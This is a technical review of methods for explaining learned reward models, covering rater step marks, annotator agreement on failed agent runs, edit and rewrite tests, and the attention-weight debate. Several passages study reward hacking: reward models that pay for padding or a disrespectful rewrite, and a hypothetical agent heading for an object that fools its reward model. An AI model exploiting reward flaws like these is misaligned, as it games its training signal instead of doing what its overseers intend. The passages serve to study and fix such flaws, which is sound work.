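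Training then pulls the reward model's attributions toward the marks. Let ξₜ be the model's attribution for step t, its total of absolute SmoothGrad values. The logistic function, σ(ξ) = 1 / (1 + exp(−ξ)), converts this into a number between zero and one, and each step adds a penalty:

−log σ(ξₜ) if the rater marked step t

−log(1 − σ(ξₜ)) if the rater did not

Suppose ξ is 3 at both the clip and the lurch, and the rater marked only the clip. Since σ(3) is about 0.95, the clip adds a penalty of 0.05 and the lurch adds 3.05. Training will therefore make the model less sensitive to the lurch and leave its sensitivity to the clip almost unchanged. (Because ξ is never negative, σ(ξ) never drops below 0.5, so an unmarked step costs at least 0.69 even if the model ignores it. This doesn't alter the direction of the push.)

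Karalus softens the ones and zeros slightly to allow for imperfect marks, and adds a penalty on the total sensitivity, because people usually consider only a few steps important. The full training objective combines these with the usual penalty for mispredicted labels:

L = L(preferences) + 0.25 × L(marks) + 0.23 × L(sparsity)

A mark indicates that a step mattered, but the model has to learn from the preferences whether the step was good or bad. Because the method relies on gradients, it also has trouble when the reward saturates. A reward model that correctly deducts the same amount for any contact has almost no gradient when the robot clips a chair, so the penalty on marks treats it as if it had missed the collision. Training would push it toward a reward that varies with how hard the robot hits the chair, whether or not the rater cares about that.

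Once a model has been trained on the marks, its attributions will tend to agree with them because the training optimizes for that agreement. A fair comparison of marks with attributions therefore needs a model trained without the marks.

Karalus tested the method on three simulated robots, Walker, HalfCheetah and Hopper, with 700 comparisons of segments up to 50 steps long. The baseline was PEBBLE, which learns from preferences alone. Karalus trained each agent for 2 million steps, measured its true reward every 10,000 steps, and averaged the results over ten runs. Agents trained with marks averaged higher rewards on all three robots, but the confidence intervals overlapped on Walker and HalfCheetah, so the advantage was clear only on Hopper. Both methods reached the same reward in the end, so the marks only made learning faster. When Karalus simulated five kinds of rater error, the marks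 gave a significant advantage in some cases and did no harm in the others.

No people took part in these experiments. A program compared segments using the true reward, and the marks came from integrated gradients applied to an agent that had already learned the task. The stand-ins for human marks were therefore attributions for a network that chooses actions, not one that evaluates them. They probably pick out moments when a skilled agent must respond closely to its situation. The Hopper result shows that accurate marks of this kind can speed up learning, but not that people can provide them or that these moments decide a rater's choice.

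Karalus acknowledges that using a simulated rater is a weakness, but argues that a study with a few participants could not have shown the gains with statistical confidence. The choice is reasonable for a first demonstration, but it doesn't measure the effort required of human raters, who would have up to 70,000 steps to go through. Karalus expects each comparison to take more mental effort but the agent to need fewer of them, and suggests that raters may find the process less frustrating than choosing between two buttons.

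### What other projects ask people to mark

Several projects do collect marks from people, usually by asking for something more limited than every step that mattered.

*Uni-RLHF* (Yuan, Hao and colleagues, 2024) presents a platform for five kinds of human feedback. In one kind, called keypoint feedback, annotators mark the few time steps in a segment that are important decision points. If an agent has to get through a locked door, these are the steps where it picks up the key and opens the door. A model learns to predict the nearest keypoint from any state, and the agent treats the prediction as a subgoal. On a medium-sized maze, this raised the average score from 59.5 to 131.7, where 100 is an expert's score. On a large maze, the score rose from 97.1 to 150.6, but that gain is less certain because there were only three runs and the standard deviation was 60.2.

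The agents evidently learned something from the keypoints. But annotators marked single segments instead of choosing between two, so they expressed no preference that the marks could explain.

*HELP* (Zhai, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses marks on a much larger scale to train a model that cuts robot recordings into useful and harmful stretches. Annotators first read the robot's instructions and break the task into milestones from 0 to 100 percent. They then mark keyframes, the moments when the state of the task changes because the robot completes a subgoal, drops something, stalls or starts to recover. They give each keyframe a progress value, which is negative if things are worse than at the start. They also describe what happened, explain the value and suggest a correction. The collection has 464,446 marks on 35,230 videos, about 13 per video.

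These marks are useful for training robots. In seven comparisons that held the number of human recovery demonstrations fixed, adding the stretches that the model kept made the improvement in success rate 1.5 to 3 times as large. But marking progress is different from marking what a rater objected to. The lurch in segment A did not set the delivery back, so an annotator following the instructions exactly could leave it unmarked, even if it was the reason the rater chose B.

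Marking is perhaps most natural for text, because a rater can highlight a phrase. Wu, Hu and colleagues introduced fine-grained human feedback in 2023, in which people select parts of a language model's answer and assign them to fixed categories, such as relevance and factuality. A separate reward model for each category can then learn from the selections, though Karalus objects that a fixed set of reward models makes the method hard to transfer to other domains. The categories partly explain why a rater marked a phrase, but they also direct the rater's attention. Someone who highlights a wrong date because the form asks about factual errors might have preferred the answer anyway.

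The time these marks take is hard to compare because the tasks are so different, but the slowest seem to be those that require an investigation. The experts who annotated failures for Zhang and colleagues needed about 27 minutes for each one, whereas Christiano and colleagues' contractors compared two short clips in seconds. Much of the difference arises because the experts read long logs and sometimes had to visit the websites an agent had used and check whether the information was missing or the agent had overlooked it. A rater who has just watched a two-second clip could mark a step in it far more quickly.

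### How far people agree

Most of the evidence on whether people mark the same moments comes from failed runs of language-model agents. Researchers ask several annotators to find the decisive step, then measure how much they agree beyond chance.

The correction matters most when one answer is much more common than the others. Suppose two people go through a run and label each step as a mistake or not, and each calls one step in ten a mistake. If they did this at random, they would still agree on 82 percent of the steps. The kappa statistic measures how far they get beyond that:

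κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Zero means no better than chance and one means perfect agreement. If the two people agree on 90 percent of steps, κ is (0.90 − 0.82) / 0.18, or 0.44. Cohen's kappa is the version for two annotators, and Fleiss' kappa extends it to larger groups. Krippendorff's alpha starts from disagreement:

α = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

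It has the same endpoints and also works when some annotators skip items. Researchers can set it to treat choosing step 41 instead of step 42 as a smaller disagreement than choosing step 3, while the standard kappas count every mismatch equally.

Three recent projects report such figures. *TRAJDEBUG* (Qi, Yin and colleagues, 2026) introduces TrajErrBench, a set of 486 failed runs. Of these, 400 come from airline and retail customer service and average 29 steps, and 86 come from programming tasks and average 120. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) annotates 220 failures, mostly by teams of agents. *Failure as a Process* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) annotates 1,184 failures by coding agents that work in a terminal.

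| Runs | What people marked | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Customer service (Qi and colleagues) | The decisive step | Fleiss' κ = 0.91 |
| Programming (Qi and colleagues) | The decisive step | Fleiss' κ = 0.674 |
| Mixed tasks, pilot study (Qi and colleagues) | Every mistake | Fleiss' κ = 0.538 |
| Mostly teams of agents (Chen and colleagues) | The decisive step | Krippendorff's α = 0.64 |
| Terminal coding agents (Zhao and colleagues) | Several labels, including the decisive error | Cohen's κ = 0.78 to 0.94 |

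Annotators choosing one step out of 30 or 120 will rarely agree by chance, so kappa is close to the share of pairs who chose the same step. That share was 91.2 percent for customer service and 66.7 percent for programming. People can evidently agree very well on the decisive step when runs are short and the rules are explicit.

The 66.7 percent average agreement between pairs of annotators on programming runs overstates how often they agreed. Qi and colleagues started with 110 runs and kept the 86 in which at least two of the three annotators chose the same step. In the other 24, all three chose different steps. Including those runs would lower the share of agreeing pairs to about 52 percent. Because every run they kept has at least one agreeing pair, the 66.7 percent average also implies that all three annotators agreed on only about half of the runs they kept.

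The pilot study is the closest of these to Karalus's format, since annotators had to decide about every step. Three computer science students examined 50 failed runs totaling 1,373 steps and could mark a mistake only if they cited specific evidence for it. Their agreement was moderate, with a kappa of 0.538. All three marked the same 381 mistakes, more than seven per run, and the agents later repaired most of the ones that were not decisive. People who mark every important step in a comparison might well agree less, since importance to a choice is a vaguer standard than a documented mistake.

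Some of the agreement in these studies may come from the procedure. Before anyone annotated the main TrajErrBench runs, three language models each proposed a decisive step, and the annotators saw all three proposals. Qi and colleagues found that a model's proposal matched the final label 53.2 to 76.8 percent of the time for customer service and 31.4 to 55.8 percent for programming, depending on the model. They point out that no single model consistently determined the result. That rules out wholesale copying, but the annotators still started from the same proposals. Three people torn between steps 12 and 30 are more likely to agree on 12 if they have all read a case for 12.

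The customer service runs, where the drafts matched the final labels more often, also had the higher kappa. This could mean that the drafts influenced people, or that those runs were easier for both people and models. To tell which, researchers would have to give the drafts to some annotators but not others. The same question applies to Zhao and colleagues' high figures, because Claude Opus 4.6 drafted each annotation with supporting evidence before two people independently reviewed the run.

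Discussion among annotators raises agreement more visibly. Chen and colleagues' alpha of 0.64 describes the marks that annotators made before conferring. The annotators then discussed the uncertain cases until everyone agreed, and reviewed samples of one another's work, so the final labels are unanimous. The alpha is therefore the better measure of independent judgment, but it is hard to interpret. Chen and colleagues write that they divided the runs evenly among the three annotators in the first round, so it is unclear how many runs more than one person marked before the discussion.

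### Which question the marks answer

Agreement on the decisive step depends heavily on how the instructions define it. Suppose one agent in a team makes up a fact, and two steps later a fact-checking agent lets it through. Zhang and colleagues ask for the earliest mistake whose correction would have led to success, which is the made-up fact. Chen and colleagues ask for the point at which failure became inevitable, which is the later step, because the run was recoverable until the checker missed the error. Two groups of careful annotators, each using one of these definitions, could agree completely within their own group and still mark different steps from the other group.

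Zhao and colleagues mark three points in each failed run: the decisive error, the point after which the agent never recovered, and the first visible sign of trouble. Half the runs had reached the first point by step 7, the second by about step 12, and the third by about step 16. A person who watched a run with these timings and disliked it could easily have been reacting to step 16. The decisive error happened nine steps earlier, when there may have been nothing to see.

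Annotators also need information that a rater might not have. Chen and colleagues found that in at least 21 percent of Zhang and colleagues' 184 failures, a developer couldn't reliably locate the cause from the recorded outputs, because the log left out what each agent had been told. Missing instructions make a mistake hard to find, but they don't affect what moved a rater, who responded to whatever was on the screen.

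These marks show where a task went wrong, which is often what a developer wants to know. Since that is a fact about the task, it makes sense to discuss disagreements and settle on one step. Doing the same for preferences would be a mistake. Two raters who mark different steps may both be correct, and persuading one to change the mark would destroy the information the researcher wanted. Raters may disagree because they care about different things, or agree only because they all marked the most obvious event.

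The same applies to filtering out annotators who differ from experts. Yuan and colleagues recruited about 100 crowd workers with no background in robotics. On a driving task, they showed them five annotated examples and discarded labels that fell below an accuracy threshold on a set labeled by experts. Together these steps raised agreement with the experts to 98 percent. This is good quality control if the experts know what the robot should do, but it removes some of the evidence if the aim is to learn what the workers themselves care about.

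Few methods ask raters directly why they prefer one option. Besides his own method, Karalus describes a 2018 one by Basu, Singhal and Dragan, in which people choose between two trajectories and say which features influenced the choice. It works only with a linear reward model, and raters name features rather than moments. The agreement figures from failed runs show that people can locate a step when the instructions define it well, but they give little indication of how consistently a rater would mark the reasons for a choice, for instance if shown the same pair a week later.

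### Moments that raters miss

Raters can mark only what they noticed. In *FARPLS*, Lyu, Das and colleagues (2024) studied how people compare robot videos and found that they often overlook less conspicuous details. Twelve participants, most of whom knew little about robotics, judged 36 pairs of videos in which a robot arm picks up one of six cans and drops it into a bin. The session took 15 minutes on average. Each participant then watched a recording of their screen and described what they had been thinking.

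One participant missed a minor collision between a can and the table. Others said they could not judge details such as power use, or that small movements were hard to see. Their standards also shifted. One participant first treated a knocked-over can as a serious fault because he thought the robot probably couldn't pick it up, then changed his mind after seeing the robot do so. Everyone named safety or efficiency as the top priority, but when they talked through their own recordings they also mentioned smooth movement, the angle of the can and how the robot gripped it.

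If a participant never saw the can touch the table, the collision did not affect the choice. It was not a critical event for that judgment, so leaving it unmarked is accurate. The developer still loses information, because the participant might have rejected the video after noticing the collision, and neither the preference nor the marks record that. An attribution based only on that rater's label has no advantage over the marks here, though a model trained on many people's labels could learn about the collision from raters who saw it.

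Lyu and colleagues responded by building an interface, also called FARPLS, that highlights such details. It has buttons that jump to collisions, to the moments when the robot picks up and releases the can, and to the can's highest point, and it charts any measurement that is unusual for the dataset. In a second study, 21 people used this interface and 21 used a plain one, and each judged 105 different pairs plus ten repeats. Those with FARPLS gave the same answer to a repeated pair 89 percent of the time, compared with 79 percent for the others. They also took longer, 1,877 seconds against 1,350, or about 16 seconds per pair instead of 12.

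When asked whether they might be overlooking important details, both groups answered near the middle of a seven-point scale (3.90 with FARPLS and 4.00 without). Lyu and colleagues take this to mean that people do not know whether they overlook details. The group with the plain interface was about as confident as the FARPLS group, though less consistent.

The gain in consistency can't be credited to the highlights alone, since FARPLS also chose the order of the pairs and gave people feedback on their attention. But highlights could well improve consistency by sending a rater back to the same events each time. That would create the same difficulty as the model-written drafts, because a rater who has just clicked a button labeled "Collision 1" is more likely to mark the collision and to weigh it in the choice. The designers based the highlights on what the first 12 participants had said they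 cared about, but a later rater might not share those concerns. Collecting marks before showing the highlights would avoid steering the marks, though raters would then miss events like the can touching the table.

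## The case for changing the behavior and scoring it again

Attributions and marks both point to a moment, but neither shows that a judgment depended on it. Showing that requires an edit test, in which researchers change the event, leave the rest of the behavior as it was, and have the result judged or scored again. Edit tests are easy to repeat with a reward model, which can score any number of altered versions without taking up a rater's time. Researchers who favor these tests use attributions to choose which events to change, then use the change in score to determine whether those events mattered to the model.

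Suppose an attribution assigns −3 to step 2 of segment A, where the robot clips the chair. Edits can show whether the model is penalizing the contact, the scraping noise at the same step or, if the attribution isn't faithful, the lurch at step 3:

| Version of segment A | Score if the model penalizes contact | Score if it penalizes the noise | Score if it penalizes the lurch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | −2 | −2 | −2 |
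| No contact, same noise and lurch | +1 | −2 | −2 |
| Contact, but the chair slides silently | −2 | +1 | −2 |
| Contact and noise, smooth recovery | −2 | −2 | +1 |

Occlusion is a crude version of this test. Occluding step 2 would remove the contact and the noise together, while an edit test changes one event that a person would recognize. (A related technique, activation patching, changes the network's internal state instead of its input.)

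### Leads from saliency maps

Michaud and colleagues combined the two kinds of evidence in 2020. They used saliency maps, both gradient and occlusion, to form hypotheses about reward models, then tested those hypotheses on altered inputs. In the grid world, they removed the goal block in one test and added a second goal block in another. With two goal blocks, the model's output stayed near 0 when the agent reached a goal, even though the agent should have earned a point.

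For the Atari game Seaquest, an occlusion map was consistently brightest over the score display, which suggested that the reward model relied on it. The display changes at the instant the player earns a point, so a model could predict the reward from those pixels alone. When Michaud and colleagues removed the display, the model's output became much noisier. A reward model for Breakout gave the same output with or without the score. Its map had been brightest over the ball, and Breakout updates its score display one step too late to help predict the reward.

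The edit confirmed that the Seaquest reward model relied on the display, but it poorly predicted how an agent would behave. An agent that learned from this reward model scored 712 with the display and 540 without it. The score of an agent that learned from the true reward fell further, from 1,746 to 934. Michaud and colleagues point out that multiplying every reward by the same large number leaves the best behavior unchanged, while a small change that swaps the best and second-best states can alter it.

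Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, tested leads about game-playing agents rather than reward models. In Amidar, a game like Pac-Man, saliency maps often highlighted the displayed score as strongly as the player's character, which suggested that the agent used the score to guide its route. The researchers froze the score, counted it down from 3,000, reset it to zero every few steps, or replaced it with random numbers. These edits hurt the agent's play to different degrees, usually because it died early, so the displayed score did influence it. But the map looked much the same after every edit. Changes in its brightness over the score correlated only weakly (0.04 to 0.27) with changes in the points the agent earned, so the researchers could not tell from the map which edits did the most damage.

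The maps also gave the researchers the impression that enemies lit up as they approached the player. Measurements over 1,000 frames gave little sign of this, and moving the enemies closer had almost no effect on the map.

Tests like these were rare. Atrey and colleagues found 11 papers that made a total of 46 claims about agents based on saliency maps, and only three of those claims came with further experimental evidence. Kim and colleagues' claim about the flipping ant is a similar hypothesis about a reward model. It could be tested by simulating a nearly identical run in which the ant stumbles but stays upright, and measuring how much the score changes.

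### Altering a stretch of behavior

Removing a score display is simple because nothing else in the game depends on it, but most events in a trajectory affect what happens later. If the robot doesn't hit the chair, it doesn't need to straighten up afterwards, and it may reach the door sooner.

In *Explaining Learned Reward Functions with Counterfactual Trajectories*, Wehner, Oliehoek and Cavalcante Siebert (2024) change the agent's actions and simulate what follows. Altering a single state instead could create a situation that no sequence of actions leads to, and it would overlook behavior that takes several steps. Each explanation pairs a stretch of the original trajectory with an alternative that starts from the same state, and gives the average reward per step for both.

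The simpler of their two methods, Deviate and Continue, starts from a state in the original trajectory and samples an action from the agent's usual behavior that leads somewhere new. After three such deviations, the agent continues as it normally would, with a 55 percent chance of stopping at each step. The method repeats this from every state and keeps the pair that does best on six criteria, including a large difference in reward, similar trajectories and short length. The other method adapts Monte Carlo tree search, a way of exploring many possible sequences of actions. It finds better pairs by the same criteria but takes about 15 seconds per pair instead of 5.

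Wehner and colleagues tried both methods on a simulated burning building, where an agent rescues people and uses a fire extinguisher. The reward model had learned from an expert agent's demonstrations, not from ratings. To measure how much the pairs revealed about the reward model, they trained a second neural network on 800 pairs, described by 46 features such as the number of people rescued. It then predicted the reward model's average reward for new stretches of behavior. These predictions correlated with the real rewards at 0.60 at most, accounting for about a third of the variation. Training on randomly altered trajectories gave much lower correlations.

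So the pairs show something general about the reward model but don't explain most of its behavior. Wehner and colleagues suggest that the network may have had too few examples or that the features lost information. The reward model was also noisy, often giving different rewards in situations that looked alike.

They did not test the pairs on people. User studies of similar explanations, for agents rather than reward models, have had mixed results. The explanations in *RACCER* (2023) helped people predict an agent's actions. In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models* (2025), people were better at identifying what in the environment had caused a failure when they saw an earlier state that would have led the agent to act as they wanted. In *ACTER* (2024), people who saw altered sequences of actions leading up to a car crash felt more confident, but non-experts were no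 better at diagnosing or correcting the failure. A developer's confidence in an explanation of a reward model is therefore weak evidence that the developer understands it.

### Rewriting a response

Written responses have no simulator, so researchers ask a language model to make the edits. Jiang, Bewley and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting Language Reward Models via Contrastive Explanations*, start with two responses that a reward model has ranked and a list of 15 attributes, such as harmlessness, clarity and verbosity. For each attribute, GPT-4o finds the relevant words and rewrites the text around them, making the preferred response worse or the rejected one better. The reward model then compares the new version with the other original response. Jiang and colleagues count the attribute as strongly relevant to the original choice if the preference flips, and weakly relevant if it doesn't.

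On two datasets of short responses, the method found flips in both directions for 69 and 80 percent of comparisons. On a third, with responses of about 800 words, it found them for only 33 percent. Whether an edit causes a flip also depends on how far apart the original scores were, so an edit can greatly lower a score and still count as weakly relevant.

Changing a response and scoring it again can reveal differences between reward models that rank responses the same way. Two models both preferred a response that withheld private information about a phone number over one that tried to identify its owner. The first model changed its preference when GPT-4o made the better response less appropriate, less assertive or less relevant, among other edits. Of the second model's five most influential edits, only those to sensitivity and informativeness reversed its preference. Jiang and colleagues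 conclude that the second model had a more trustworthy basis for the same preference. However, they also found that this model correctly favored a response that avoided helping someone bet on dog fights, but scored it even higher when it was rewritten to be disrespectful.

These conclusions require each rewrite to change only the attribute it targets, and language models tend to tidy up other things as they go. Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024), in *RATE*, correct for this by rewriting twice. Let y be a response with some attribute. They ask GPT-4o to remove the attribute, which gives y′, and then to put it back, which gives y″. The estimated effect of the attribute is:

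effect = R(y″) − R(y′)

Both versions have been through the rewriter, so any tidying it does should affect both scores and cancel out. For responses that start without the attribute, the rewriter adds it first and then removes it, so the second score is subtracted from the first. Averaging these differences over many responses gives the attribute's average effect on the score.

Reber and colleagues tested this on film reviews by measuring the effect of starting with a vowel, which should not matter. They added typos only to reviews that started with a vowel. One of these scored −7.6. GPT-4o rewrote it to start with a consonant and also corrected the typos without being asked, which raised the score to −5.6. Comparing the original with this single rewrite would suggest that starting with a vowel lowers the score by 2 points. Rewriting the review again to start with a vowel left the score at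 −5.6, so comparing the two rewrites gives an effect of zero. As the researchers added more typos, the estimates from single rewrites became increasingly wrong, while those from double rewrites stayed close to zero.

The correction matters for real reward models too. Researchers often say that reward models favor long responses, but a simple comparison of long and short responses also includes the effects of everything else that differs between them. Reber and colleagues found much smaller effects of length with double rewrites and suggest that the reported bias may be mainly an artifact of such comparisons. Double rewriting costs only about $60 for 25,000 reviews. However, it measures an average effect across responses, so an attribute that raises half the scores and lowers the other half could have an average effect of zero and still decide many individual comparisons.

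### Adding a behavior and taking it away

He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *RewardExplainer*, return to individual comparisons but don't use a fixed list of attributes. They train a language model, the explainer, to read two responses and describe behaviors that could account for the difference in score, such as "Directly answers the question before providing additional context." A description passes only if adding the behavior to the lower-scoring response raises its score and removing it from the higher-scoring response lowers that response's score.

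In one example, a user asks why cattle can fly. Adding "No—cattle cannot fly" to the start of the worse response raised its score from 0.30 to 3.03. The better response already began by saying that cattle can't fly, and moving this statement to the end of the explanation lowered that response's score from 7.06 to 5.75.

The explainer first learns from descriptions written by GPT-4o. It then trains on its own suggestions, with those that passed both tests as the preferred examples and the same number of unsuccessful ones as the rejected examples. He and colleagues trained three explainers for each of three reward models and evaluated them on 300 new pairs of responses, with three descriptions per pair. The table gives the percentage that passed both tests:

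| Reward model | Contrastive explanations | GPT-4o's descriptions | Trained explainers |
|---|---|---|---|
| FsfairX | 21 | 36 | 44 to 48 |
| Skywork | 23 | 35 | 38 to 41 |
| RM-Mistral | 19 | 38 | 43 to 45 |

The trained explainers scored 38 to 48 percent, about twice the 19 to 23 percent for contrastive explanations, but this comparison is a little unfair to Jiang and colleagues. In this test, GPT-4o picked three of their attributes for each pair, whereas their own method edits all 15 and reports which ones matter. The trained explainers beat GPT-4o's untrained descriptions by a smaller margin, 3 to 13 percentage points. Training on the test results clearly helped, since the same explainers scored only 25 to 40 percent after the first stage.

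More than half of the trained explainers' descriptions still failed, although a language model rated them highly for describing real differences between the responses. This supports treating explanations as leads, because a real difference between two responses may not affect the score.

Passing also requires only that the score move in the right direction, by any amount. An edit that moved the score at random would therefore pass one test half the time and both a quarter of the time. The results in the table can't be compared directly with that quarter, because contrastive explanations passed each single test only 25 to 30 percent of the time, well below the half expected from random changes. Some failures may have occurred because the rewriting model found no suitable edit. A pass would be more informative if the score had to change by a minimum amount, based on how much it moves after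 an irrelevant edit.

The results were nevertheless good enough to improve the reward models. He and colleagues used behaviors that had passed both tests to identify superficial habits that earned undeserved reward, such as padding an answer or restating the question. They added these habits to poor responses and trained the reward models to keep preferring the better responses. On a benchmark that tests for such habits, FsfairX improved from 70.2 to 77.8 percent, compared with 74.8 percent after training on the same amount of ordinary preference data. Skywork, which started out stronger, barely improved.

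### Problems with edits

An edit may produce behavior unlike anything the reward model saw in training. The second row of the corridor table has this problem because it requires a chair that scrapes along the floor without anything touching it. Atrey and colleagues raise the same objection to blurring and masking, which create images the game could never display. They instead change the game's internal state, such as an enemy's position, and have the game draw the new image. Wehner and colleagues' simulated alternatives are realistic for a similar reason.

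Developers sometimes also need to know how a reward model responds to unrealistic inputs, because an agent that learns from the model may find behavior that no rater ever saw. Michaud and colleagues imagine adding an object to their grid world that removes every goal block when the agent reaches it. Because their reward model rewards the absence of goals, the agent would go straight to this object, where the true reward is zero.

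A realistic edit often changes several things at once. Steering the robot around the chair removes the contact, the noise and the lurch, so you can't tell from a higher score which of them mattered. Atrey and colleagues call this a "fat-hand" intervention, a term from causal modeling research for a manipulation that also changes other relevant parts of the system. Wehner and colleagues' own example has the same ambiguity. A car that drives straight earns a reward of 4 and one that swerves toward the next lane earns 2, but the lower reward could be for swerving or for getting close to the other lane.

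Even text edits that look small have this problem. One of He and colleagues' examples tests whether a reward model favors asking the user which type of wave they mean. The worse of two responses ended with the irrelevant question "Are there water waves on the moon?" Replacing it with a question about types of wave raised the score by 2.5 points. Removing a similar invitation from the better response lowered its score by only 0.3, so much of the 2.5-point rise could come from removing the question about the moon. He and colleagues had two language models grade how well their edits preserved everything else. The average grades were above 9 out of 10, so high grades don't rule out this kind of mistake.

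The usual remedy is to make more edits. In the corridor example, a researcher could simulate a robot that clips the chair and recovers smoothly, then one that lurches in an empty corridor. For text, a double rewrite removes errors that occur in both directions, but only if the rewriter makes the same unintended changes whether it is adding or removing the attribute, and those changes affect the score equally whether or not the attribute is present. If GPT-4o corrected typos only when making a review more positive, some of the bias would remain.

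Single edits can also miss events that matter only in combination. Suppose the robot clips two chairs, and the model deducts three points in total whether there is one collision or several. Removing either collision alone would leave the score unchanged, which would suggest that neither mattered, although removing both would raise the score by three points. Testing every combination of 100 steps is impractical, as it is for exact Shapley values. An attribution can help by narrowing the candidates. If it narrows them to five events, there are only 32 versions to score, including the original. But the candidates must include both collisions, and occluding one step at a time would miss them for the same reason as a single edit.

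An edit tests only what someone thought to change. A fixed list of attributes can't reveal a preference outside the list, and He and colleagues' explainer can still miss one. Michaud and colleagues warn that their methods could give developers a false sense of security for this reason. A failed prediction is good evidence that an explanation is wrong, but the model may have other preferences even if many predictions succeed.

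### The model's judgment and the rater's

Rescoring an edited behavior with the reward model shows how the edit changes the model's score, but not how it would change a human rater's judgment. Even if the edit is clean, both scores come from the same model, so the new score carries over any mistake the model made in learning from the labels.

Removing the bump makes the model favor segment A, but the rater who would have disliked the lurch even without the bump still chooses B. Smoothing out the lurch instead doesn't change the model's score, but the rater would now forgive the bump and might well choose A. Both edits correctly identify what matters to the model, but they would mislead a researcher who took the results as facts about the rater. To learn what matters to the rater, the researcher has to show the rater the edited segments.

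Existing human labels can help in a more limited way. When He and colleagues looked for undeserved rewards, they kept only behaviors from pairs where the reward model had disagreed with the human choice. A behavior that passes both tests on such a pair is a plausible reason for the model's mistake. Neither the human label nor the edits show why people preferred the other response.

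## Do attributions show what the reward model used?

If an attribution is wrong about what the reward model used, it can be right about what the raters cared about only by luck. Whether it is right about the model is also the easiest part of the dispute to test, because a researcher can examine the model's internals, alter its inputs and score as many versions as needed. Most of the evidence concerns attention weights, and much of it comes from text classifiers, where researchers were already arguing about attention weights in 2019.

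### The argument over attention weights

When *Attention is not Explanation* (Jain and Wallace, 2019) was published, a common way to explain a text classifier's decision was to shade each word by its attention weight and treat the darkest words as the reason. Jain and Wallace tested this mainly on an LSTM that reads a text in both directions and produces a summary at each word. The classifier bases its prediction on an average of these summaries, weighted by attention. They reasoned that if the weights explain the prediction, words with large weights should also rank highly on other measures of importance, and shifting attention to different words should change the prediction.

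They used Kendall's tau, a rank correlation that is 1 when two rankings match and around 0 when they are unrelated, to compare the attention weights with gradients and with the effect of deleting one word at a time. On IMDb film reviews, attention had an average correlation of 0.37 with gradients and about 0.30 with deletion. On messages about baseball and hockey, the averages ranged from 0.05 to 0.14. Gradients and deletion agreed with each other better than either agreed with attention, by more than 0.2 on average, so noise from irrelevant words probably doesn't explain attention's low correlations.

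Jain and Wallace then changed the attention weights while leaving the rest of the trained classifier alone. In one negative review, much of the attention fell on the word "waste", a plausible reason to call the review negative. They found another set of weights that emphasized "was" instead and gave the same prediction, a 0.01 probability that the review was positive. Shuffling the weights at random changed the output by a median of only 0.006. Many examples in every dataset behaved like this. The main exception was hospital records of patients with diabetes, where a few words are strong evidence and moving attention away from them changed the prediction.

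In *Is Attention Interpretable?*, Serrano and Smith (2019) set the largest attention weight to zero and checked whether the classifier's decision flipped. They did the same with a random weight for comparison. They considered the results tentatively positive for attention, but removing even the largest weight left the decision unchanged in the vast majority of cases.

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted the low correlations but objected to the experiments that replaced the attention weights. Jain and Wallace had searched for new weights separately for each text, after training. This showed that other weights could produce the same prediction, but not that any model would learn them in training. An average IMDb review has 179 words and the prediction is a single number, so we would expect many sets of weights to fit. Wiegreffe and Pinter also argued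 that attention can be one explanation of a prediction without being the only one.

They proposed several better tests. One was to train the classifier with equal weights on all words and see whether it got worse. On news articles, the F1 score (a measure of accuracy where 1 is perfect) fell only from 0.964 to 0.960. Since the classifier performed almost as well without learned weights, shuffling them tells us little about attention in general. On the diabetes records, equal weights lowered the score from 0.775 to 0.706.

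Another test transferred the LSTM's weights to a simpler network that processes each word separately. Wiegreffe and Pinter compared these weights with equal weights, with weights the simple network learned for itself, and with weights from an "adversary". The adversary was a model they had trained to match the LSTM's predictions while distributing its attention as differently as possible. The table gives the simple network's F1 scores:

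| Source of the weights | Diabetes | Anemia | Film sentences | IMDb |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| The simple network | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| The LSTM | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| The adversary | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The LSTM's weights helped on all four tasks, and the adversary's were much worse on three of them, so learned attention is not arbitrary. But the test measures whether the weights identify words useful for the task, a kind of importance that Wiegreffe and Pinter describe as independent of the model. For example, "waste" can be excellent evidence that a review is negative even if this LSTM relied on something else.

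Part of the trouble is that the weights apply to the summaries, not to the words. The LSTM reads the whole text, so its summary at "waste" can hold information about any other word. Jain and Wallace also tried a network that summarizes each word separately. Its attention had a correlation of about 0.65 with gradients on IMDb, compared with 0.37 for the LSTM. Tutek and Šnajder (2020), in *Staying True to Your Word*, point out that nothing in a classification task encourages an LSTM to keep each summary close to its own word. They added training penalties that do, and concluded that attention can then give a faithful interpretation.

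A large weight can also point in the wrong direction. Liu, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Attention-Model Explainability through Faithfulness Violation Test*, took the part of each input with the largest weight, removed it, and checked whether the model became less confident in its prediction. If the model became more confident, that part had been working against the prediction, and they counted a violation. They averaged the results over three ways of removing something:

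| Explanation | Yelp reviews | News topics | Questions about images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention weight | 31% | 28% | 40% |
| Attention weight × gradient | 2% | 3% | 6% |

The test is a little unfair to raw attention, which is never negative and so can show only that a word mattered, not in which direction. But readers of a heatmap usually take the highlighted words as reasons for the decision, and on Yelp reviews they would be wrong about the top word nearly a third of the time. Multiplying attention by the gradient largely fixes this. Integrated gradients, which also has a sign, had violations in 4 percent of cases for one model and 23 percent for another. Liu and colleagues found that violations became more common as they added layers to a model, so results from small classifiers may not hold for large reward models.

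### Sensible explanations that fail

Readers can't make up for these problems by rejecting heatmaps that look wrong. In *Fine-grained Sentiment Analysis with Faithful Attention*, Zhong, Shao and McKeown (2019) studied models that judge how one person or group in a sentence feels about another. They trained one model's attention to match the words that human annotators had marked as expressing the feeling. They then showed crowd workers the attention from this model and from one trained without the marks, using sentences that both models had judged correctly. In about 700 evaluations, workers found the first model's attention sensible 93.3 percent of the time and the other model's 87.9 percent.

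To test whether the trained attention was also faithful, the researchers masked each word in turn to find the one whose removal most reduced the model's confidence. They then ranked the words by attention weight. On average, that word ranked about 17th, and the words above it had 69 percent of the attention, compared with the 50 percent expected if attention were random. So the explanations that people found sensible 93.3 percent of the time were worse than chance at locating the word that mattered most to the model.

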